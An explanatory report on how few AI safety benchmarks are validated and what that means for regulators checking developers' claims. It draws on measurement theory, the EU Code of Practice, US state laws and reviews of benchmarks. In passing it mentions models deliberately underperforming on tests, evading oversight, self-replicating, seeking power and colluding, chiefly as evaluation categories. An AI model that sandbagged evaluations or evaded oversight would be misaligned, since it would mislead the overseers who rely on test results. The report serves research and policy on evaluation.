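# Safety benchmarks for AI: how few are validated, and what that means for checking developers' safety claims

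## What a safety benchmark is and what it means to validate one

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test inputs and a scoring rule, used to compare AI models on some aspect of safety, such as whether a chatbot helps with a crime or repeats an ethnic stereotype. Most of these models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which take in and produce text. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, buyers and officials read them, and several laws now call for some kind of safety testing. Hundreds of safety benchmarks exist, but far fewer come with evidence that they measure the attribute in their title. Psychologists and educational researchers, who have had the same problem with tests for people for over a century, call gathering this evidence validation.

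### From a prompt to a score

A benchmark has three parts. The prompt set is the list of inputs. The scorer is everything that turns a model's answer into a score: the person or model that judges it, the written rubric, the scale, and the threshold for a pass. The aggregation rule combines the scores into one number.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the prompt set contains a request from a man who asks how to put a tracking app on his ex-girlfriend's new phone without her noticing. The model declines and tells him that covert tracking is illegal, but adds that such apps usually require a few minutes with the unlocked phone. It is unclear whether this counts as a refusal. On HELM Safety, a public leaderboard from Stanford, two language models grade each answer on a five-point rubric, and their grades are averaged. If the grades run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and one judge gives 1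 while the other gives 0.75 because of the hint about the unlocked phone, the answer scores 0.875.

A plain average keeps the answer's score of 0.875. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) audited the leaderboard's data in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*. They counted an answer as a pass only if both judges gave it full marks, so this answer fails under their rule. It passes if the threshold is one half.

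HarmBench, one of the five datasets behind HELM Safety, has 400 prompts, and the headline score is the mean across the five datasets. If the tracking request were one of those 400 prompts, giving full instructions instead of a clean refusal would lower the headline score by 0.0005 on a scale of 0 to 1. The mean also hides how a model's scores vary across datasets. A model that scores 0.75 on all five ties with one that scores 1 on three of them, 0.75 on another and 0 on the last. Stewart and colleagues allow that this may be good enough for an overall ranking, but nobody can conclude from a tie or a small lead that one model is safer than another in any particular respect.

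### Red-teaming, audits, capability tests and the missing answer key

In red-teaming, experts play the malicious user, repeatedly guessing where a model is weak, testing the guess by hand and revising it, as Lee and Lee describe in *Towards Safe and Ethical AI*. An audit is broader: experts from inside or outside the company examine what a system can do, what it is fit for and whether it complies with regulation. Because they tailor the work to the system, they can examine risks that nobody had specified beforehand. A benchmark is less flexible because its inputs are fixed, but this lets anyone run it on any model, cheaply and many times. The comparison may be unfair even though every model takes the same test. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that using the same procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for valid measurement. For example, if a prompt was in one model's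 training data but not another's, it is not the same test for both.

A capability benchmark usually tests what a model can do, while a safety benchmark mostly tests what it will do when someone asks. A mathematics test has an answer key. In an example from Freiesleben (2026), *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 continues with 21, and a scorer can count every other answer as an error. The man's question about tracking has no such key. One reason is that the answer is free text, and Lee and Lee compare grading it to grading essays. Another is that the concept being measured is hard to pin down. *Position* (Wallach and colleagues, 2025) compares evaluating generative AI to measuring ideology or democracy in the social sciences, where the concept is abstract and people disagree about what it is. Refusal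 is also not always right. A worker at a women's shelter who asks how tracking apps get onto phones should get an answer, and the wording of her question might hardly differ from the man's.

In April 2024 MLCommons, a consortium of companies, universities and research organisations, released a trial version of a safety benchmark with 43,090 prompts. It used Llama Guard, a model from Meta, to judge whether the answers were safe. Three people then graded a sample of 1,320 answers. All three agreed in 85 per cent of cases, so even the human grades were not a fully reliable answer key. Llama Guard agreed with the people about 70 per cent of the time. Of the 660 answers it had marked unsafe, they considered only 358 unsafe.

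Even if the scorer makes no errors, a perfect result shows only that the benchmark's prompts exposed no weakness, and an attacker can write other prompts. MLCommons named its best grade "low risk" because a benchmark can reveal safety problems but cannot rule them out.

### Data, claim and warrant

Stewart and colleagues treat the interpretation of a benchmark score as an argument with three parts. The data are the model's passes and failures on each item. The claim is the conclusion someone wants to draw from them, here that a model with a higher score refuses harmful requests more consistently (or, more loosely, that it is safer). The warrant is what justifies drawing that conclusion from the data, here the assumption that the answers depend only on the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

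People seldom dispute the data. The problem is nearly always in the warrant, because a model can pass for more than one reason. Training may have made it decline requests like the one about the phone. It may instead have seen that exact prompt in training and learned the expected reply, which researchers call contamination. *AI Measurement Science*, a Stanford textbook (Truong and Koyejo, 2025), describes contamination as an alternative causal path, in which memory produces the score instead of ability. Or the model may have misunderstood the question, and the judges mistook a muddled answer for a refusal. All three produce the same result, but only the first gives any reason to expect the model to refuse similar requests from other people.

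Validating a benchmark means collecting evidence that its scores support the conclusions drawn from them. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) quotes the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The same set of scores can justify one conclusion but not another.

### Reliability and the kinds of validity

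Validation uses several kinds of evidence, and its terms are older than AI. A test's construct is the attribute its makers want to measure. The examples below are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The test gives much the same result on repetition, or when irrelevant details change | A model that scores 0.82 today scores about 0.82 tomorrow, with the prompts in another order |
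| Construct validity | Evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the construct | Models pass because they decline harmful requests, not because they fail to understand them |
| Convergent validity | Tests of the same construct agree with one another | Two refusal benchmarks from separate teams rank ten models in nearly the same order |
| Discriminant validity | Tests of different constructs agree less than tests of the same construct do | Refusal scores do not simply follow scores in mathematics |
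| Predictive validity | The score predicts what happens outside the test | Models with low scores later give more dangerous help to real users |

Reliability is the easiest property to establish and to overrate. A judge with a constant bias is perfectly repeatable. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) observes that a benchmark can also give the same score every time while leaving out much of its construct. Such an omission is a failure of what psychologists call content validity, or coverage. Truong and Koyejo give the example of a safety test made up only of adversarial prompts in English, with no manipulation over several turns of conversation and no attempt to override the operator's instructions to the model.

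Agreement between tests is stronger evidence, but it is easy to overrate. Two refusal benchmarks might agree because both measure refusal, or because they share a judge model or one team borrowed the other's prompts. To separate such explanations, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed in 1959 measuring several constructs, each by several methods, and checking whether scores cluster by construct or by method.

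Discriminant evidence also requires a prior view of which constructs should be unrelated. Cronbach and Meehl called such a view a nomological network, a map of how a construct should relate to other constructs and to things one can observe. Freiesleben wants researchers to draw the map before they write any test items, then check whether the scores correlate as expected. If they do not, either the test or the map may be at fault, and no rule settles which, though he advises suspecting the benchmark first. According to Salaudeen and colleagues, AI constructs still lack an explicit map of this kind. Fairness metrics are an example of the danger of working without one. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites earlier work by Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach, who showed that these metrics routinely measure constructs other than their stated targets.

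### Two views of what validity is

Measurement theorists disagree about what validity is a property of. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that it is a property of the test, which is valid if the attribute it measures exists and variations in that attribute cause variations in the scores. A thermometer easily meets both conditions. A refusal benchmark might meet them too because, as Stewart and colleagues argue, an identifiable training process induces the tendency to decline harmful requests, so that tendency could exist and could cause the answers. A benchmark for "safety" as a whole is much less likely to meet them, because the word covers bias, toxic language, leaks of private data and refusal, which do not necessarily rise and fall together.

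In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Kane (2013) treats validity as a property of a proposed interpretation or use of test scores, so the same scores may be valid for one purpose but not another. Whoever proposes the interpretation or use states each inference that leads from the test answers to a decision, along with its assumptions, and others examine whether the reasoning holds.

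The two views would differ on a refusal score that predicted quite accurately how many complaints a chatbot would draw, if nobody could say what attribute of the model produced the score. On Kane's view, a company could validly use the score to choose between two chatbots, whereas on Borsboom's the score would be a useful predictor but would not measure anything.

Freiesleben thinks the existence condition is too demanding for language models, because research into their inner workings has so far isolated mechanisms for narrow tasks such as addition, but little that corresponds to a broad attribute like reasoning. Borsboom objects that the use-based view makes validity cover so many considerations, including ethical ones, that it becomes hard to say where anyone has established it. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, holds that "validity" now covers both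 what a score means and whether a given use of it is justified, and that these two concerns are incompatible.

In practice, the gap between Borsboom's and Kane's views of validity is narrower. Truong and Koyejo, in the 2026 edition of *AI Measurement Science*, adopt Borsboom's conditions as the standard but concede that data alone cannot show whether a test meets them, because different causal structures can produce the same responses. Validation therefore needs several kinds of evidence, which is roughly what Kane asks for. Kane's version has a practical advantage for safety, because it requires anyone using a score to say what they intend to use it for.

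### Broader claims need stronger evidence

The framework by Salaudeen and colleagues starts with the claim. It first separates claims about a criterion, which can be measured directly, from claims about a construct, which cannot. A claim needs more evidence the further it is from what was measured.

Suppose a model passes 96 per cent of the prompts in a refusal benchmark. The claim "The model refuses 96 per cent of these prompts, as these judges score them" needs little more than a check that someone ran the test properly. "The model refuses harmful requests from the public" needs evidence that the prompts cover the range of such requests and that the result holds in other languages and longer conversations. "The model will contribute to less harm than its predecessor" needs predictive validity, meaning evidence that benchmark scores predict harm in use. "The model is safe" is a claim about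 a construct, and needs all of this evidence plus an account of what safety consists of. A developer's safety claim, meaning a statement that a model or the way it is deployed is acceptably safe in some respect, can be as narrow as the first of these claims or as broad as the last.

*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief that Stanford drew from the same work, uses a capability test called GPQA as its example. GPQA has 448 graduate-level science questions, and experts with doctorates get about a third of them wrong. According to the brief, a high score largely supports the claim that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It gives weaker support to a claim about specialised scientific questions in general, and hardly any to a claim about general reasoning. The brief advises policymakers to ask what a company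 claims, what it tested, and whether the two match. It also warns that benchmarks which miss what matters could lead officials to trust unsafe systems or restrict safe ones.

This framework grades each kind of validity as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient". Its authors call these judgements subjective, and the framework has no rule for combining them. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), which applies the framework to the question of whether AI agents could escape human control, therefore adds its own rule. A claim counts as speculative if its evidence is insufficient on any kind of validity, and as highly plausible or highly implausible if most of the grades are reasonable. The paper acknowledges that this rule can discard information.

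"Validated" is short for "validated for this claim, to this degree", so the same benchmark can be validated for a modest claim but not for an ambitious one. One review counted 210 safety benchmarks, but evidence of their validity is scarce. Truong and Koyejo say this is because new benchmarks appear faster than researchers can study how well they measure. A benchmark without that evidence may still measure exactly what its makers intended, but nobody has checked well enough to know.

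## What laws and safety frameworks require compared with what benchmarks cover

Most laws and policies on frontier models (the most capable AI models of the day) now call for developers to assess how dangerous those models are. None of the eleven documents compared below specifies a benchmark that every model must be tested on or a score it must reach. Only the European Union's Code of Practice defines in any detail what makes a test good enough.

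### What eleven documents require

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. Its Article 55 applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, whose failures could do harm across the EU. Developers must evaluate these models with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and must attack them to look for weaknesses. The article does not list any protocols. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted, gives the detail. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signing the Code is voluntary, developers can show in other ways that they comply with the Act, and the Commission can enforce the rules from 2 August 2026.

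Three US states have passed laws on frontier models: California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). All three laws follow the same template, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Large developers must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks (DLA Piper, 2026). Each developer chooses the tests and thresholds in its framework.

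From January 2028, Illinois will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent third party for a yearly compliance audit. Neither California nor New York has an equivalent requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the requirement as a shift from transparency to verification.

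At the federal level, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a voluntary accord, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, in September 2026. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor to assess whether those controls work, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. The AI Risk Management Framework, an older voluntary document from the US standards agency NIST, recommends that organisations test their systems, review whether their metrics are appropriate, and write down which risks they cannot measure.

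Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to set thresholds beyond which it would consider a risk intolerable, and to assess whether its models had crossed them. The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 goes further on measurement. The list accompanying Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) names nine governments and nine companies as signatories. They will develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, supported by common technical standards, and publish non-sensitive results in a standard format so that people can compare them. A shared format does not help if the tests measure different things. Developers will support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

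The companies' own policies describe their thresholds in words. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a similar one. OpenAI uses automated tests as proxies for such abilities, then checks the results with slower studies, for example by experts.

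| Document | Requires testing? | Names a test? | Sets a pass mark? | Gives criteria for a valid test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes, including adversarial testing | No | No | Only "state of the art" |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Yes, usually with outside evaluators | No, but lists kinds of test | No, developers define measurable risk tiers | Yes |
| California, SB 53 | Risk assessment under the developer's own framework | No | No, the developer sets thresholds | No |
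| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | No | No | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California, with yearly audits from 2028 | No | No | No |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Internal controls and an external auditor | No | No | No |
| Seoul commitments (voluntary) | Yes | No | No, each company sets thresholds | No |
| NIST framework (voluntary) | Recommends it | No | No | Partly, recommends reviewing metrics |
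| Paris Call (voluntary) | Promises a common evaluation framework | No | No | Not yet, promises common standards |
| OpenAI's policy | Yes | No | No, thresholds are in words | Partly, further studies check automated tests |
| Anthropic's policy | Yes | No | No, thresholds are in words | No general criteria |

Legislators have set figures for things that can already be counted, such as computing power, revenue and fines. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. But there is no agreed way to measure how much a chatbot helps a novice to make a weapon. Most of these documents leave it to the developer to decide which test result would show that a model had crossed such a threshold.

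### What the Code of Practice means by rigour

The Code goes much further than the other documents. During a full risk assessment, signatories must evaluate models with "high scientific and technical rigour", which consists of internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the results are as accurate as science allows within the test setting. The glossary suggests ways to demonstrate it, such as using large enough samples, keeping test data out of training, repeating the evaluation under different conditions and reporting how well human annotators agree. Reproducibility means others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. A developer who did all this would catch many cases of contamination and unreliable scoring.

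Testers also have to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as likely attackers could, and minimise the risk that it deliberately underperforms. The developer then reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The samples let officials read some of the answers instead of relying on the score.

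External validity matters most for safety claims because it concerns the world outside the test. Under the Code, evaluators should calibrate a test well enough for its results to represent the model's behaviour elsewhere. This demanding definition is close to predictive validity, but the evidence the Code suggests is much weaker. A developer may demonstrate external validity by, for example, documenting the test environment, how varied it is and how it differs from real use. Such a document shows that a gap exists between test and reality, but not how much the gap changes the result. Elsewhere, the Code tells developers to leave a safety margin for the uncertainty of their assessments, and lists the historical accuracy of similar assessments as one thing to consider. Measuring that accuracy would require comparing past test results with later events.

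The definitions do not mention construct validity, though the glossary covers part of it by suggesting controls for confounding variables. A test of "power-seeking" could be accurate in its own setting and easy to reproduce, but still measure how well a model follows instructions in a role-play instead of power-seeking. To detect this, the developer would need to compare tests in the way Campbell and Fiske proposed.

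The standard of rigour does not apply to the "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated ones, that signatories run between full assessments. Benchmark scores also help determine when a developer is exempt from independent outside evaluation. A developer can skip that evaluation for a given risk if the new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an older reference model. To qualify, the new model must, among other conditions, score no higher on relevant light-weight benchmarks, where a higher score means more dangerous ability. The rule's safeguards include a wide margin for measurement error and a requirement that there be no other reasonable grounds to think the new model riskier. Even so, if a benchmark missed a dangerous ability, the developer could more easily avoid the outside evaluation that might have found it.

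### Mapping 194,955 benchmark questions to the Code

The Code singles out four systemic risks: attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. It also lists model capabilities (what a model can do) and propensities (what it tends to do) that could contribute to such risks. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) investigated how much of this list existing benchmarks cover.

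They went through the public documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google and listed 23 benchmarks that these companies used. MMLU, a set of exam questions across 57 subjects, was the only one that all five used. The researchers left out tests of coding and mathematics, which they judged to have little direct relevance to safety, and selected five of the rest. They then added Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions written by experts, to see whether a newer benchmark would do better.

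MMLU supplied 115,700 of the 194,955 questions and BBQ, a test for social stereotypes, another 58,492. The others were CommonsenseQA (10,962), Big-Bench Hard (6,511), Humanity's Last Exam (2,500) and TruthfulQA (790), which tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods. Most of these benchmarks test knowledge or reasoning, and only BBQ and TruthfulQA are designed to detect a particular kind of bad behaviour.

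The researchers used a language model to label the questions. Experts first labelled a sample of 597 questions by hand, with at least 30 from each benchmark, using a list of 13 capabilities and 9 propensities. (The final Code lists 14 capabilities and 10 propensities. It adds capabilities that could seriously infringe fundamental rights, and separates misalignment with human intent from misalignment with human values.) The researchers then had three models label the same sample and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed best with the experts. Its Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. Gemini then labelled the whole collection, giving each question every label that seemed to apply.

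| Category in the Code | Questions | Average share per benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact) | 104,640 | 61.6% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 17.2% |
| Lack of performance reliability | 36,258 | 31.2% |
| Processing several media, such as text and images | 9,502 | 7.9% |
| Tendency to use capabilities harmfully | 1,857 | 12.4% |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 | 0.02% |
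| CBRN capabilities | 17 | 0.004% |
| Power-seeking and resistance to changes of goal | 15 | 0.1% |
| Self-reasoning | 11 | 0.2% |
| Autonomy | 5 | 0.002% |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0% |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 | 0% |
| Automating AI research | 0 | 0% |
| Colluding with other AI systems | 0 | 0% |
| Conflict or poor coordination with other AI systems | 0 | 0% |

The table leaves out seven categories with between 169 and 1,353 questions each. Each share is an average of the benchmarks' percentages, so that MMLU does not dominate the result. The shares add up to more than 100% because a question can have several labels. Some counts differ slightly within the paper. For example, another of its tables lists 106,680 questions on hallucination.

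### How far to trust the counts

The large numbers overstate how much the benchmarks cover. MMLU accounts for 88,648 of the questions on hallucination, because the labelling counts a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination. By that rule, almost any exam tests for hallucination. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that most of the 9,502 questions on several media only describe a picture in words. The 813 questions on misalignment mostly come from philosophy exams, where a model can show that it knows ethical theories without showing whether it would act on them.

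The MMLU total of 115,700 questions matches the benchmark's full public download, but the test itself has only about 14,000. Most of the download is an auxiliary training set of 99,842 questions from other sources, which do not count towards a model's score. Removing them would shrink the biggest categories considerably and could not add questions to the nearly empty ones.

One count looks like a labelling error. Gemini labelled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as testing a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, and the paper calls the exam the only benchmark that tests this meaningfully. But it is an academic exam with set answers, and a question about classical philology, for example, seems unlikely to reveal harmful tendencies. Exactly 1,852 of its questions also carry the hallucination label, so Gemini may have attached both labels to most of the exam.

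These problems also affect the paper's figures for the four systemic risks. The Code does not specify which capabilities and propensities contribute to each risk, so the researchers decided this themselves and added up the labels. The labels for harmful manipulation equalled 88.2 per cent of the number of questions, compared with 1.7 per cent for CBRN risks, 0.8 per cent for cyber offence and 0.4 per cent for loss of control. The manipulation figure consists mostly of the hallucination and bias labels. Of the 3,396 labels counted for CBRN risks, only 17 are for CBRN capabilities, while 1,857 are for the doubtful category of harmful use. All but 31 of the 844 labels for loss of control come from the misalignment questions. Coverage of the three smaller risks is therefore even lower than these percentages.

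The agreement figures are weak evidence of how well Gemini labelled the rare categories. The experts saw 317 questions from MMLU. If Gemini's own count is right, a random sample of that size would contain fewer than 0.1 questions about cyberattacks on average. The kappa values of 0.75 and 0.82 therefore reflect performance on common categories, and Gemini could have missed most questions in the rare ones without noticeably lowering them. The researchers reply that the gaps are too large for labelling errors to explain. A simpler reason to believe the zeros is that all six benchmarks consist of questions with set answers, and a model cannot copy itself to another computer or hide its actions from a supervisor by answering such questions.

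The choice of benchmarks is a bigger limitation. The paper's table shows that OpenAI and Anthropic used tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, but none of these is among the six benchmarks. The study also leaves out coding tests, which makes it less surprising that no question bears on automating AI research, since much of that work is programming. Other omissions are HarmBench, the MLCommons benchmark, tests in which a model works as an agent with tools, and the confidential evaluations that developers commission from outside groups, such as METR and Apollo Research. Prandi and colleagues say they deliberately limited themselves to what developers publicly present as evidence.

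The study shows that a developer could report good results on six well-known benchmarks, with nearly 200,000 questions in total, and have almost no evidence about three of the four risks in the Code. It does not show that nobody tests for loss of control or help with weapons. It also measures only coverage. A question labelled "autonomy" may measure autonomy poorly, and a benchmark with thousands of such questions would still need validating.

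### Why the frameworks came first

The European Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, describes safety benchmarks for systemic risks as "still in development". Legislators could act before these benchmarks were ready because a law can set a procedure without specifying the methods. Article 55 refers to the state of the art, which the Code defines as the forefront of research at the time. The Code also requires each signatory to write a framework that defines its own measurable risk tiers. The law thus leaves technical decisions to the Code, which leaves some of them to the developers, who are closest to the models.

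The Code's drafters openly chose not to include key performance indicators, which would have given numbers to measure compliance by. In the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they told readers not to expect any in the final version and strengthened the reporting duties instead. Suggestions on method came from elsewhere. In May 2025, two months before the final Code, RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collected practices for making evaluations of general-purpose AI (GPAI) internally valid, externally valid and reproducible, including some for benchmarks. As the title indicates, these practices were not yet settled.

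It is also easier to agree on a procedure than on a benchmark. All the signatories in Paris could endorse "rigorous evaluation standards" because the phrase does not make anyone's model look bad. A named benchmark with a pass mark would have passed some companies' models and failed others, and the companies would have had good technical reasons to object, since hardly any benchmark has enough validity evidence to justify a pass mark. A meeting can also produce a declaration in a day, whereas building and validating a test takes money and far more time.

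There is a serious case for doing things in this order, because fixed numbers go out of date. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Code's drafters warn that the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations may have been appropriate when it applied to a handful of models, but may soon not be. They had assumed that only about 5 to 15 developers would fall under the rules on systemic risk. Computing power is at least easy to measure. A pass mark on a benchmark would probably go out of date sooner, because developers could train towards it and new models might soon all pass. The drafters would rather have the AI Office keep adding guidance.

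Rules may also create demand for tests that nobody had much reason to build before. *Bench-2-CoP* takes its categories from the Code and proposes a new benchmark based on the Code's list. It also mentions AIR-Bench, an earlier safety benchmark that compares models against the concerns of regulators in different jurisdictions. The Paris signatories plan a public repository that could include benchmarking tools. This is evidence that regulation influences which tests people build or propose, but it doesn't show whether regulation leads them to validate those tests.

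The main objection is that developers choose the evidence by which others judge them. A developer in Illinois could base its framework on a weak benchmark, set a generous threshold and pass a compliance audit by keeping to both, because the auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework. The audit would usefully expose a company that skipped its tests or misreported the results, but not necessarily one whose tests were poor. The Paris Call has a similar problem. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, points out that it contains no shared risk limits, and the French safety group CeSIA complains that it is too weak. Under the Code the developer has less freedom, because it has to justify its choices to the AI Office, which can demand more samples from its evaluations. How well this works depends on whether officials have the expertise to recognise a bad test.

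Benchmark numbers go stale, which is a good reason not to write a particular benchmark or pass mark into law, but developers should still have to give evidence that their tests measure what they claim. The Code shows that lawmakers can ask for such evidence without naming a test, and its definitions of validity will not go out of date when the next model appears. The three state laws could have included a similar requirement, which would have given auditors grounds to question the tests as well as the paperwork.

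## Reviews of published benchmarks

The first place to look for evidence that a benchmark measures what it is meant to measure is the paper that introduced it. Two reviews have examined such papers and recorded what was defined, measured and justified in each. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) covers 210 safety benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) covers 445 language model benchmarks, most of which test capability. Both reviews assessed the benchmarks from these papers, without rerunning them.

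### Known and unknown risks

Yu and colleagues searched a preprint server and the proceedings of conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. They looked for papers whose title or abstract contained "benchmark" and a word such as "safety", "bias", "privacy" or "adversarial". They counted any effort to prevent or reduce harm from AI as safety work, so the sample covers topics from jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round a model's refusals) to fairness in medicine.

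The reviewers read the papers in batches. After 160 benchmarks, further batches of 10 to 15 showed no new patterns, and they continued to 210 to make sure. The 210 are therefore a sample, and there may be many more safety benchmarks. Stopping when nothing new turns up works well for identifying the kinds of weakness benchmarks have, but poorly for estimating how common each kind is.

The coding scheme has nine questions, most of them answered yes, no or partly. One author coded each benchmark, a second reviewed the labels, and they settled disagreements by discussion. Because the second author started from the first one's labels, nobody knows how often two people working separately would have agreed. Yu and colleagues describe the exact counts as "indicative trends".

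The first question is what kind of risk a benchmark looks for. The four possible answers come from the Rumsfeld matrix, a risk-management tool that classifies risks by awareness (whether safety testers have the risk in mind) and understanding (whether anyone has studied it or confirmed examples of it).

| Class | Aware? | Understood? | Example of what a benchmark looks for | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
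| Known knowns | Yes | Yes | Toxic replies to a fixed list of prompts | 170 (81%) |
| Known unknowns | Yes | No | New jailbreaks of an expected type, found by automated search | 33 (16%) |
| Unknown knowns | No | Yes | Failures on data unlike the training data, a problem familiar to other researchers | 5 (2%) |
| Unknown unknowns | No | No | Herd behaviour that appears only when several models interact | 2 (1%) |

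The 81 per cent figure is a weaker criticism than it sounds, because it partly reflects how most benchmarks are built. Of the 210 benchmarks, 186 use a fixed set of data, and people who write fixed prompts usually have a risk in mind already. A benchmark for a known risk can still measure that risk well. Yu and colleagues reply that capability benchmarks keep expanding into new areas, and that safety benchmarks have more reason to do so because an undiscovered failure can hurt people.

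The borders between the classes are also debatable. One example of an unknown known is a benchmark that deals with contamination, which is a fault in a test rather than a harm done by a model. Moving a few benchmarks between classes would change the two smallest shares a lot, but known risks would still dominate.

Only 72 of the benchmarks (34 per cent) come with a statement of which risks they leave out, though it would take only a paragraph. Without one, a buyer or an official can easily take a good score on a list of toxic prompts as a sign that the model is safe in general.

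### Pass rates, severity and single exchanges

In 166 of the benchmarks (79 per cent), the main or only result is a pass rate or a failure rate. These rates are easy to calculate and compare, but every failure counts equally. HarmBench, for instance, has a single attack success rate for all its categories, so reciting a copyrighted text counts as much as helping with a chemical weapon.

Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks include grades for how severe a harm is, and only 14 of those give a justification for the grades, such as earlier research or an industry standard. The grades in the other 22 are based on their creators' judgement or labels from a language model, or are given without a reason. Without a justification, nobody can tell whether a 4 on a scale of 1 to 5 is twice as bad as a 2 or a hundred times as bad.

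Some authors also call the failure rate the "probability" of unsafe behaviour. But the rate holds only for the benchmark's own prompts, and real users ask other things in other proportions. (Yu and colleagues sketch a way of turning refusal rates into estimates of how often users would see harmful answers.)

In 143 of the benchmarks (68 per cent), the model gets one prompt and gives one answer. Such a test cannot produce evidence about longer conversations, so the written record is enough to establish a gap. In a longer conversation, a man who wants to track his ex-girlfriend might begin by asking how parents monitor a child's phone and get to his real question five messages later.

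The figure for grounding is harder to interpret. Of the benchmarks reviewed, 79 (38 per cent) had definitions or measures based on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. Readers can then see whose idea of harm a benchmark uses, but they still need evidence that its prompts and scorer reflect that idea, and a benchmark whose developers invented their own definition may be a better test.

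Yu and colleagues found that authors acknowledged uncertainty in their results in 198 of the 210 cases (94 per cent), though usually as a disclaimer. Those who did more mostly had several annotators vote on each item or reported how often the annotators agreed, which addresses reliability but not predictive validity.

Yu and colleagues make ten recommendations. To widen coverage, benchmark authors should state which risks they leave out, search for new ones, and treat familiar machine-learning failures as safety problems where they could hurt people. They should describe a failure rate as an observed frequency, justify any severity scale, and report how uncertain the results are. They should also define each construct, record the exact versions of the model and the judge, draw on real use when writing prompts, and revise the benchmark with help from the people it concerns.

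The team turned this advice into a checklist of 37 items and applied it to AIR-Bench 2024, whose risk categories come from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies. AIR-Bench met 7 items in full and 15 in part, and failed the other 15. It makes clear whose values defined harm and compares the judge model with human graders (kappa of 0.86), but it reports refusal rates without confidence intervals and tests only single exchanges.

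Many of the checklist items need only a few sentences of documentation, and Yu and colleagues mark these as low effort, so an author could do fairly well on the checklist without gathering any new evidence. The high-effort items, such as monitoring how often real users make each kind of request, come much closer to validation. The team's own demonstration benchmark, on how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental health problems, suggests how hard these are. Its judge model agreed exactly with an expert on 77 per cent of 30 sampled items.

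### Capability benchmarks in the news as safety tests

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles that each introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for what language models can do. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, a language model screened out all but 522, and 29 experts excluded another 77 and coded the rest. Of the 445 benchmarks, 18.5 per cent covered reasoning and 8.1 per cent, or about 36, covered alignment, the category closest to safety.

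The Oxford Internet Institute's press release, *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), described the benchmarks as tests of "capabilities and safety". The headlines in The Guardian (*Hundreds of safety tests for AI models are flawed, say experts*, Booth, 2025) and Tom's Guide (*AI safety tests are heavily flawed, new study finds*) mentioned only safety, although the Guardian article said the tests also check effectiveness and the Tom's Guide article mentioned problem-solving. The percentages that follow describe all 445 benchmarks, so they are good evidence about how researchers build benchmarks in general, but only indirect evidence about safety benchmarks.

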